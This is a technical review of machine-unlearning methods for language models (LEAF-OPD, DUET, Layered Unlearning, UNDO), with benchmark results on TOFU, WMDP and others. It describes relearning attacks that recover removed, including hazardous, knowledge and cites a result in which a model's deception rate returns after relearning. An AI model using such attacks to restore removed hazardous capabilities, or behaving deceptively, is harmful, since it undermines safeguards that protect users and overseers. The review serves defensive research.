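The table gives Pang and colleagues' TOFU results, including their runs of LLMU. The middle columns show ROUGE-L on the forgotten and remaining authors.

| Task and model | Forgotten authors | Remaining authors | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, Llama 2: original | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.624 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Oracle | 0.408 | 0.983 | 0.627 | 1 |
| LLMU | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.600 | 0.003 |
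| LEAF-OPD | 0.003 | 0.938 | 0.689 | 0.014 |
| 1%, Qwen3: original | 0.933 | 0.914 | 0.635 | 0.007 |
| Oracle | 0.386 | 0.897 | 0.647 | 1 |
| LLMU | 0.670 | 0.651 | 0.589 | 0.054 |
| LEAF-OPD | 0.003 | 0.676 | 0.642 | 0.097 |
| 10%, Llama 2: LLMU | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NPO | 0.136 | 0.168 | 0.188 | 0.007 |
| LEAF-OPD | 0.007 | 0.936 | 0.677 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

LEAF-OPD kept Llama 2 usable on the 10% task, where LLMU collapsed completely. It did worse on Qwen, which lost about a quarter of its score on the authors it was supposed to retain.

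LEAF-OPD has the best forget quality in the paper on the 1% task, but that task has only 40 questions, and the lead over LLMU amounts to two questions on Llama 2 and one on Qwen. On the 10% task, its forget quality is close to the 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ that Maini and colleagues measured for a model that had unlearned nothing. Forget quality does not depend on what the model writes, so refusing to answer does not determine the score. A low score could mean that the model still favours the right answer, or that it favours it less than the oracle does. In either case, LEAF-OPD does not reproduce a model that never saw those authors.

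On RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, LEAF-OPD lowered Llama 3 8B's average forget score from 76.9 to 16.0. The best competing method, which uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals, reached 24.2. LEAF-OPD's scores ranged from 5.9 on plain questions to 29.2 on adversarial prompts. The model's knowledge of related people fell from 87.6 to 77.1.

On MUSE's news task, verbatim recall fell to 5.2, below the oracle's 20.8, and factual recall fell to 25.6, below the oracle's 33.1. Utility dropped from 55.2 to 32.5. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because they require only that recall be no higher than the oracle's and that utility be above zero.

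The method is slower than its simpler rivals but still cheap. Training Qwen3 8B took 20 minutes, compared with 7 for LLMU.

### Whether a learned refusal counts as removal

Refusal is the wrong target for a developer trying to match an oracle. The TOFU oracle guesses rather than refusing, and gets enough of the wording right to score about 0.4. A model that refuses every question about one private person but answers questions about others also reveals that this person's data was the subject of a request. The templated refusals that Yao and colleagues tried with LLMU have the same problem. When the aim is to prevent misuse, refusal is a good response and should be judged by how hard it is to get around.

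Neither paper shows that the knowledge has been removed from the weights, and some of their results suggest that much of it remains. When DUET copied only the teacher's most likely token, the Harry Potter score still fell to 5.7, about the same as with 1,000 tokens. If that token starts a refusal, the loss in this version has no term for the correct answer, so making the refusal more likely was enough to produce the score.

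LEAF-OPD's changes are stored in a LoRA adapter, and removing the adapter leaves the fine-tuned teacher. Pang and colleagues tested that teacher without the instruction to withhold, and it scored 0.93 on the forgotten authors.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their students learn refusals from an instructed teacher, while a second loss, based on NPO, lowers the probability of the forgotten name. They then made Qwen3-VL 8B choose among four answers with no option to refuse, where guessing gives 25%. Trained with both losses, the model was right 15.8% of the time. Without the second loss, it was right 50% of the time, although its written answers still scored 4.9 out of 5 for not revealing anything. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal can hide knowledge without removing it. But with only the second loss, the model was right 58.3% of the time, so their results don't support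 a simple split in which one loss removes the knowledge and the other teaches refusal.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar gap on TOFU's 10% task. Refusal training alone scored 61 on forgetting, and adding the paper's own unlearning method raised the score above 80 and slightly improved utility.

In theory, a model can also retain information that tests of its outputs cannot detect. A model's last layer turns its internal state into logits. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, consider a direction in that state which the last layer converts into the same addition to every logit. Softmax cancels the addition, so no amount of information stored along that direction affects the output. Their proof shows only that this is possible. To check whether it happens, they trained a small decoder on the internal states of unlearned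 models, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. After NPO, one model answered a question about a news story with 2004, while the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end. The same test could be applied to DUET and LEAF-OPD, which also train on outputs alone.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a more forgiving standard. It counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if it cannot be recovered without changing the weights. The paper classifies NPO and RMU as erasing knowledge and reports that its method of reading hidden knowledge finds nothing after either, which is hard to reconcile with what Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered after NPO. An instructed teacher clearly conceals its knowledge, because one sentence restores its answers. Even by this standard, DUET's student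 is at least partly concealing its knowledge, given how often a request for fan fiction got the answer out of it. LEAF-OPD's higher scores on adversarial prompts suggest that its student is too.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost its knowledge or only refuses to reveal it. A relearning test would help, but neither paper ran one. Both students may well relearn the knowledge easily, because they start from their teacher's weights, and Lee and colleagues found that matching outputs made relearning much harder when the student started from random weights.

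## Layered Unlearning: removing data in stages to resist relearning

Two papers from 2024 reported relearning tests in which the fine-tuning data did not contain the answers. The models still recovered the answers, whether the unlearning had used gradient ascent or training on replacement labels. Layered Unlearning tries to prevent this kind of recovery by removing the forget set in stages.

### Recovery from related text

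In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about those authors, leaving out one book title per author, and asked for the missing titles. When asked to complete a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books, the unlearned model made up "Tensor Law". After the attack, it gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan".

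They also attacked a Llama 2 7B model that had unlearned Harry Potter using Eldan and Russinovich's alternative labels. They left every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the relearning text. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned one answered "Hermione Granger".

Both attacks recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, but longer gradient ascent also brings the model closer to collapse.

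An attacker may be able to restore unlearned knowledge without any of the forget set. For WMDP, Hu, Fu and colleagues used GPT to write general background paragraphs from public articles, and checked that none answered a test question. A judge model rated answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after gradient ascent through LoRA adapters, and 5.2 after relearning from these paragraphs. When NPO was used for unlearning, relearning raised the average from 1 to 5.08. Ordinary fine-tuning also restored knowledge in models unlearned with SCRUB or with KL-penalised gradient ascent, which resembles LLMU without its random answers.

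These scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The sample answer from an unlearned model is mostly broken text, so part of the rise may come from restored fluency. The tests where the model fills in a single missing name are more convincing.

A small experiment suggests why related text is enough for relearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. When they fine-tuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony", "Mark" became more likely too. Seventeen relearning steps recovered the pair in every test if it had appeared seven times in the lists, but never if it had appeared only once. The forget loss had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them.

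### Recovery from unrelated facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal, under which the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero. For example, after a model unlearns that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its weights should be the same as they would be if the true year were 1949, apart from random variation in training.

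They estimate this with an attack. They divide a set of facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some of the facts doesn't help anyone guess the others. After the model has unlearned all five groups, they fine-tune it on four (628 facts) and test it on the fifth. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

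Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with retain training, RMU, and training on wrong answers, which resembles training on WHP's replacement labels. The facts were dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a filtered version of WMDP. When they limited the loss of retained accuracy to 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The attack often worked even without retain training.

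Guessing inflates this rate somewhat. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the model would still have recovered about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

The exception was a set of random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35% for gradient ascent and the wrong-answer method, but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31% after the same attack, so the first two methods may have come close to removing them. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts can overestimate robustness. TOFU is such a test, but Hu, Fu and colleagues' attack on it shows that fine-tuned facts can also be recovered.

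### The staged procedure

Qian and colleagues suggest that these results occur because ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a single inhibitor that suppresses all of it. Fine-tuning on any part of the forget set would then disable the inhibitor, and the rest of the knowledge would return.

Layered Unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors instead of one. It splits the forget set into k parts, or folds, F₁ to F_k. With R as the ordinary retain set, stage i computes

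θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁, F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fᵢ, R ∪ Fᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ F_k)

Here U is an existing unlearning method. At stage i, it starts from the previous stage's weights θᵢ₋₁, unlearns the first i folds, and retains everything else. Layered Unlearning is a way of applying U, so it has no forget loss of its own.

Suppose a company wants to remove a list of private addresses and splits it into folds A, B and C.

| Stage | Unlearns | Retains | Inhibitor it should create |
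|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and R | One that covers A |
| 2 | A and B | C and R | One that covers A and B |
| 3 | A, B and C | R | One that covers all three |

In stage 1 the model must keep giving the addresses in B and C, so it can't suppress all addresses and has to learn something specific to A.

If an attacker later fine-tunes the model on B, the inhibitors from stages 2 and 3 should stop working, since both cover B. Nothing then suppresses C, but the stage 1 inhibitor still suppresses A. Fine-tuning on C should disable only the stage 3 inhibitor and recover neither of the other folds. Fine-tuning on A should disable all three inhibitors and bring back every address.

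The protection could also work in both directions. If Stage 2 creates an inhibitor for B alone, relearning A would not restore B. Qian and colleagues say that whether the protection works in one direction or both depends on the underlying method.

### Two small demonstrations

Qian and colleagues first tested the idea on a classifier with 145 weights, nearly all attached to points on a 12 × 12 grid. The classifier had to distinguish clusters of points on a plane from a uniform background. To unlearn A and B, it had to label their clusters as background while still recognising those in R.

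In a version with A at the centre and B around it, the inhibitor is visible in the weights. Stage 1 lowers the weights at the centre to forget A and raises those around it to keep B. This contrast remains after stage 2, so relearning B raises the outer weights without restoring A.

The second test used a one-layer transformer and sequences made of three tokens. Here, unlearning meant giving all three tokens equal probability after a token from A or B. The table shows accuracy on one fold after relearning the other, averaged over ten runs.

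| Model | Relearned | Tested on | Ordinary unlearning | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | B | A | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Classifier | A | B | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Transformer | B | A | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | A | B | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The classifier gained protection in only one direction, as the theory allows, while the transformer gained some in both. The transformer's accuracy still rose from about 0.33 after unlearning to above 0.5, so some of the effect carried over, although Qian and colleagues describe its inhibitors as fully independent.

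They also moved parts of the layered transformer into the ordinary one. Moving the attention weights, which control how the model uses earlier tokens, cut accuracy on B after relearning A from 0.78 to 0.55. Moving the embedding weights alone did not help. This places most of the resistance in the attention weights, at least in a model this small.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

Qian and colleagues then applied the procedure to Zephyr-7B with two methods, RMU and SimNPO, the bounded relative of gradient ascent. They split 735 WMDP questions at random into three folds, fine-tuned the unlearned models on some folds, and tested them on the rest. The fine-tuning attack used either multiple-choice questions or raw text on the same material. Each cell below gives accuracy after the question attack, then after the text attack. Guessing would give 25%.

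| Relearned → tested | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 41% / 48% | 31% / 44% | 54% / 52% | 42% / 45% |
| C → A | 43% / 50% | 26% / 36% | 52% / 55% | 42% / 47% |
| C → B | 39% / 44% | 34% / 42% | 48% / 44% | 45% / 42% |
| A → B | 41% / 45% | 40% / 49% | 47% / 45% | 41% / 35% |
| A → C | 45% / 49% | 50% / 54% | 50% / 54% | 41% / 40% |
| B → C | 46% / 48% | 50% / 54% | 54% / 53% | 40% / 41% |

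With RMU, staging protected earlier folds from an attacker who had later ones. After the question attack on C, accuracy on A was only 26%. Staging mostly made things worse in the other direction, and relearning A brought accuracy on C back to 50%, compared with 45% without staging.

SimNPO gained less protection for fold A than RMU did, and Qian and colleagues call its improvement weaker. Staging still lowered SimNPO's accuracy after every attack in the table. This is encouraging for methods descended from gradient ascent, though the result comes from one model and one benchmark.

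RMU steers activations towards a random direction, so the benefit might have come from using a separate direction for each fold. Qian and colleagues tested this by giving each fold its own direction. The question attack on C still brought A back to 40% without stages, but only to 25% with them, which supports staging as the cause.

Before the attacks, Layered RMU scored only 15% on fold A, which is odd because a model guessing at random would be very unlikely to score that low on 245 questions. The model may have favoured one answer letter, or it may still have recognised the right answers and avoided them.

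### What remains exposed

Fold order matters because an attacker with material from fold A can recover much of the rest. A developer would presumably put the most sensitive material in A and the material an attacker is most likely to find in C. Nobody seems to have tested this ordering, since Qian and colleagues assigned questions to folds at random. It could fail if the most sensitive facts leak.

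Retraining on raw text is a stronger attack against RMU than retraining on questions. When the attacker relearned B and tested A, staging gave a ten-point advantage against questions but only four points against text. With four folds, relearning B from text brought accuracy on A back to 51% after layered RMU, compared with 47% after ordinary RMU.

Qian and colleagues accepted any model that lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on retained material, but the actual losses were smaller. In the three-fold WMDP tests, MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 57% with layered RMU and to 55% with layered SimNPO. The largest loss in any experiment was five percentage points. But these are all multiple-choice scores, which can miss a loss of fluency.

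The attacks were also limited in that they all used the same learning rate and batch size. Qian and colleagues justify this by noting that these settings broke ordinary RMU and SimNPO, but a defence can hold at one learning rate and fail at another. Deeb and Roger tried many combinations of learning rate and training length against RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

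Each added fold lengthens training and adds a stage that needs its own tuning. The model also has to distinguish every pair of folds, which means three pairs for three folds and 45 for ten. Qian and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on unrelated data.

Even perfect resistance to these attacks would not show that the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts hidden in separate places in a model, because exposing some would not expose the others. Layered Unlearning is designed to create nearly this situation. If the inhibitor hypothesis is right, the method makes knowledge harder to reach but leaves it in the weights. That could help against misuse, but it doesn't satisfy a request to delete someone's data.

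### Combining it with LLMU or distillation

Nobody appears to have published a combination of Layered Unlearning with LLMU or with any of the distillation methods. LLMU could work in principle, because the folds not yet unlearned could be added to its normal data. But fold A would undergo gradient ascent at every stage, and ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. Repeating it on A would probably make the model collapse sooner, unless the developer dropped or weakened the forget loss on folds the model had already forgotten.

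Fixed targets would avoid that problem. If UNDIAL always took its targets from the original model, Elm's target logit in the four-token example would stay at 2 through every stage. If each stage instead treated its own starting weights as the original model, the target would fall from 2 to −1 to −4. The closest evidence comes from the small transformer, which learned from sequences generated with the flattened probabilities. Those probabilities were a fixed target, as in distillation, and staging helped in both directions.

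### Other attempts to make ascent resist relearning

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found independent support for the inhibitor hypothesis. They estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that probability. After unlearning, the larger change was usually an increase in influence against the answer, whereas erasing the knowledge should have reduced the influence of the neurons that favour it.

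Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient ascent with retain training. The penalty discourages changes in the neurons' negative influence, so the forget loss has to weaken the positive influence instead. They tested it on facts about celebrities that Llama 3.2 3B had learned in pretraining. All the models below scored zero on the forgotten facts before the attack. The last three columns give accuracy on facts outside the relearning data.

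| Method | Retained facts, before attack | After relearning 10% of the forget set | After relearning 30% | After unrelated instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Ascent with retain training | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

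SSIUU recovered far less than the method it builds on, though NPO came close to matching SSIUU. On Qwen 2.5 3B, SSIUU scored 4.8% after relearning a tenth of the forget set but 29.4% after relearning three-tenths. The test sets were probably small, since 4.8% matches one question in 21. The evaluation also lacked an oracle to show how much a model without the knowledge would have learned from the attack.

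Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation and are common to many examples. Gradient ascent mainly changes the model along these dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ²:

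recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. An attack that recovers 90% along one direction recovers only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. This fits the inhibitor hypothesis, because relearning a few examples can undo a change along shared directions for all the others.

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. It therefore suits methods like RMU that act on activations, and LLMU would need a different version. It barely helped on its own. Under Deeb and Roger's attack, adding it to RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

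The gains came from combining Layered Unlearning with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. With only a forget loss that makes layer outputs unlike the original ones, accuracy after the attack was 55.8%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Adding CIR lowered it to 37.2%, and adding Layered Unlearning as well lowered it to 31.6%. MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%, so this combination resisted relearning without much damage to the model. Xiao and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, but it helped inconsistently.

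Resistance to a small attack may not extend to a slightly larger one. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a version hardened against relearning kept the QwQ model's deception rate at about 4% after ten relearning examples, but the rate rose to about 85% after 25.

Relearning may not require the forgotten examples. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A developer who continued training such a model on permitted data could accidentally undo the unlearning.

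In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) try to slow relearning. Their method combines gradient ascent and retain training with a step that shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise. They measure resistance by adding up how far the model's error on the forget set stays above its final level during relearning. Their experiments used image models, so they don't show how the method would work on language models.

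The theory behind it offers limited assurance. Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on the delay that grows with the loss on the forget set, so a higher loss makes a long delay possible but does not guarantee one. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent. When *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) attacked unlearned models on TOFU with stochastic gradient descent, it recovered nothing from any method. The oracle's score did not change either, so that attack could not distinguish robust methods from fragile ones.

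## Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO: copying an unlearned model into new or damaged weights

Nearly every method so far trains the original model's weights to produce different outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues tested whether this prevents relearning when the target outputs are perfect. It did not, so they tried training fresh weights, or weights they had deliberately damaged, to reproduce an unlearned model's outputs.

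### Copying a perfect teacher

Distillation methods such as UNDIAL have to estimate what an oracle would predict. Lee and colleagues used models small enough that they could train the oracle itself. They ran the experiment in two settings, both with scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
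| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | All four operations mixed with English text, about 100 million tokens |
| Oracle's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition, subtraction and English text, about 100 million tokens |
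| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English text |

They then trained two students, one starting from the original model and the other from random weights, to match the oracle's predictions by forward KL on both the material to keep and the material to remove. Both reached a KL divergence close to zero, so they behaved almost exactly like a model never trained on Korean or multiplication problems.

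The relearning attack fine-tuned both students and the oracle for 500 steps at ten different learning rates. At every learning rate, the student that started as the original model relearned quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The attack was severe enough that even the oracle reached 50% accuracy on multiplication and division, as Lee and colleagues note in an online discussion of the paper. In the language setting, though, the attacker used less than 1% as much Korean text as the original model had trained on.

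Alternatively, the student with the original weights might learn anything faster because it had trained for longer overall. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no control model with the same amount of extra training but no Korean. Leftover knowledge is still the more likely explanation, because other relearning tests have often recovered facts that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

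A toy version of the address example shows how two models can have the same outputs and relearn at very different speeds. Suppose Elm's logit is the product of two weights, a and b, where a responds to the woman's name and b converts that response into her street. If b is zero, Elm's logit is zero whatever the value of a, so no test of the outputs can distinguish two models that differ only in a. If the other three logits are also zero, Elm has a probability of 0.25, and training on "Elm" gives its logit an upward gradient of 0.75. The gradient for b is 0.75 times a, so one step of size 1 raises b by 0.75a and the logit by 0.75a². The logit rises by 3 if a is 2, but by only 0.0075 if a is 0.1.

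This is a problem for methods that distill within the original weights, such as UNDIAL, SHRED, DUET and LEAF-OPD. A better teacher can bring their outputs closer to an oracle's, which is all a benchmark like TOFU requires, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning. Hu and colleagues describe SHRED as resilient to relearning, but they attacked it with 40 examples about invented authors the model had learned about in fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used millions of tokens to attack an ability learned in pretraining, so both results can be right.

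### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer outside the laboratory has no oracle to copy. Unlearn-and-Distill uses an ordinary unlearned model instead:

1. Apply a cheap unlearning method to the original model to produce the teacher.
2. Train a randomly initialised model of the same design to match the teacher's predictions on the pretraining data, using forward KL.

Lee and colleagues tried teachers made with three unlearning methods. The first, Gradient Difference (GradDiff), is another name for gradient ascent with retain training. The second, Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt), trains the model towards equal probabilities for every token on the forget set. In the four-token example, its target is 0.25 for each street, so it has a stopping point, unlike ascent. The third method was RMU.

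MaxEnt gave the cleanest teacher. In the language setting, it raised Korean loss from 3.5 to 12.4, about what uniform guessing over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give, while English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. GradDiff also left English mostly intact, but it pushed Korean loss above 30 at every learning rate, far past uniform guessing. RMU did worse, raising English loss to 5.46 even at the lowest learning rate tried, while Korean loss reached only 7.3.

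In both settings and with all three teachers, the distilled student relearned much more slowly than its teacher. Some students relearned almost as slowly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student processes Korean text during distillation, but the teacher's predictions on that text contain almost no useful information for it to learn.

RMU in the arithmetic setting was the weakest case. The RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% on multiplication and division, whereas the MaxEnt teacher got 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student resisted relearning better than its teacher but much less well than the other students. Lee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how well the teacher separates the two abilities.

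The practical advantage over filtering is that far less data needs labels. To filter the training data, a developer has to label every document. Here only the data for the short unlearning step needs labels, and the paper puts that at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. This figure may be slightly low. In the language experiment, MaxEnt ran for 100 steps on batches of four documents of up to 2,048 tokens each, which could come to 0.04% if every document were full length.

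Nobody appears to have used an LLMU model as the teacher. One reader of Lee and colleagues' online summary suggested distilling the models in which Yao and colleagues had reduced hallucinations, to see whether the improvement would last. The experiment would be useful, but models unlearned with LLMU tend to produce blank or repetitive text, and a student could learn to do the same. In Zhong and colleagues' DUET experiments, a student that copied a model unlearned by gradient ascent inherited much of the damage.

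### What the teacher can give away

A model can stop showing an ability and still leave traces of it in its output probabilities. Lee and colleagues found this when they removed the ability to tell stories involving trees from a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and distilled the result into a smaller student. The student was vulnerable to relearning the ability. They say that filtering the data would have avoided this.

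Leaving the unwanted text out of the distillation data, without unlearning first, also failed in a preliminary experiment. The student still performed well on the forget data because the teacher's predictions on similar harmless text were enough to teach it. In the address example, suppose a developer removes every sentence that gives the woman's address but keeps "Her brother lives at 12 Oak Street". If the teacher associates the family with Elm Street, it may still give "Elm" a high probability after "12", and the student copies that probability. Filtering did work in the English and Korean setting, where the two kinds of text have little in common.

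A commenter named Fabien questioned whether unlearning adds anything to filtering. He argued that an RMU model behaves roughly like a classifier that outputs noise when it detects harmful text and the original model's predictions otherwise. Distilling it would then be much the same as filtering with that classifier, and a developer might do better to train a proper one. Lee and colleagues replied that small differences in the predictions on harmless text are probably important, and that unlearning lets a developer start from harmful behaviour already observed in the model instead of guessing which documents will cause it. Neither side had run the experiment that would settle this. The TinyStories result suggests that the small differences can matter, at least when the two kinds of text are similar.

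### UNDO

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) tries to save some of that cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it. The three steps are:

1. Unlearn, to get suppressed weights θ_suppressed.
2. Damage a copy of those weights: θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN
3. Distil the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy, until the copy recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has completed one pass over the pretraining data.

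N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. When both are 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1, so each new weight is 0.4 times the old one plus 0.06 times the noise. At this setting, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, even though the method's name mentions only noise. In the language model's feed-forward layers, which connect 320 units to 1,280, the noise lies between −0.061 and 0.061. A weight of 0.05 there shrinks to 0.02, and the noise then shifts it by at most 0.004.

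In the two-weight example, shrinking reduces the weight a from 2 to 0.8. The first relearning step would then raise Elm's logit by 0.48 instead of 3. That protection lasts only if a stays small during distillation. If the model also needs a for harmless sentences about the same woman, training it to copy the teacher on those sentences will tend to increase a again.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned teacher's performance under attack and 1 is that of a model trained on filtered data. For example, if the attack brought the teacher to 80% accuracy and the filtered model to 50%, an UNDO model that reached 65% would score 0.5.

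The UNDO experiments used MaxEnt teachers and varied the damage level α from 0.1 to 0.8. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. In the language setting, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic setting, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At an α of 0.6, distillation used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the compute of retraining.

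The noise scale, β, mattered much less. Lee and colleagues tested values from 0.05 to 1, and the choice made a clear difference mainly when α was only 0.1. Values below 1 often worked as well as 1 or better. They also report, from less thorough tests, that distillation was faster when they added all the noise at once than when they spread it over several rounds.

### Comparison with UNDIAL, SAM and RepNoise

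Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with several other methods after 0, 40 and 500 relearning steps. UNDIAL is the most relevant comparison because it also distils but keeps the original weights. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted material.

| Method | How it tries to prevent relearning | Result after the longer attack |
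|---|---|---|
| GradDiff and MaxEnt alone | No specific defence | Good before the attack, then rapid recovery of the removed ability |
| UNDIAL | Fixed targets with the unwanted token lowered | Less robust than UNDO |
| SAM | Flatter loss around the unlearned weights | Substantial loss of protection |
| RepNoise | Noise in internal representations | Substantial loss of protection |
| UNDO | Damage to all the weights, then distillation | Closest to filtered data |

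UNDO had the best combination of retained performance and resistance at every attack strength. SAM's result fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that SAM helped only inconsistently.

However, the methods compared did not use equal amounts of compute. UNDO repaired its model on a fifth to a third of the pretraining data, while MaxEnt needed 100 steps for language and 10 for arithmetic. Nobody ran the methods that use less compute for a comparable amount of training, although the oracle-matching experiment suggests that longer training on outputs would not have been enough. For UNDIAL, the paper lists twelve learning rates but no values of γ, the setting that controls how far the target lowers each token, so UNDIAL might have done somewhat better with more tuning.

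### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B

The results were much less clear on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model of about 2 billion parameters. They had trouble with WMDP's own forget and retain texts, especially in biology. They suspected that the two sets differed in so many incidental ways that a method could tell them apart without learning what made a text hazardous, much as LLMU can learn to recognise a format. To reduce those differences, they had Gemini Flash write questions and answers from both sets.

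One UNDO experiment used MaxEnt and RMU teachers with α at 0.25 and β at zero. This setting adds no noise and multiplies every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 would restore the teacher exactly, so any lasting resistance to relearning has to come from how the weights move during distillation.

UNDO slowed relearning with both teachers, in biology and in cybersecurity. But MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. UNDO was among the best methods on biology but only competitive on cybersecurity.

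A larger α was not an option, because the model never recovered from it.

| α | MMLU after distillation | Share of answers known, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 32% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

The last column uses the same rough correction as for LLMU's WMDP results. By that estimate, even the mildest setting removed a fifth of the general knowledge that MMLU measures. At 0.6, the value that worked so well on the small models, the model did no better than guessing.

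Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation data. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google trained Gemma on, and they did not have the original training data. If Gemma needed the same 20–35% of its corpus as the small models did at an α of 0.6, it would need 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used.

The explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments also differed in the kind of data they used. Half of the distillation data in the language experiment was Korean, so the student was trained directly to copy the teacher's near-uniform predictions on the unwanted text. The Gemma data was mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and general instructions, with no dedicated set of hazardous text. More data of that kind might restore MMLU without giving the same resistance.

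The WMDP experiments used a wider range of attacks, with different training texts, formats and sequence lengths. In some of them, the attacker shrank the weights by 5% before relearning, and RepNoise was much weaker against these than against the others. All of the attacks relied on relearning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test UNDO against other ways of drawing out an ability, such as jailbreaks.

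### What it costs

The 60–80% figure counts training steps, so it may overstate the saving in computation, because the teacher also has to compute predictions for every token during distillation. A forward pass takes about a third of the work of a full training step, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation. On that estimate, 60–80% of the steps takes about 80–107% of the computation, and the saving disappears at the upper end. In the language setting, smaller batches during distillation (240 sequences, compared with 400 in pretraining) would reduce the computation again.

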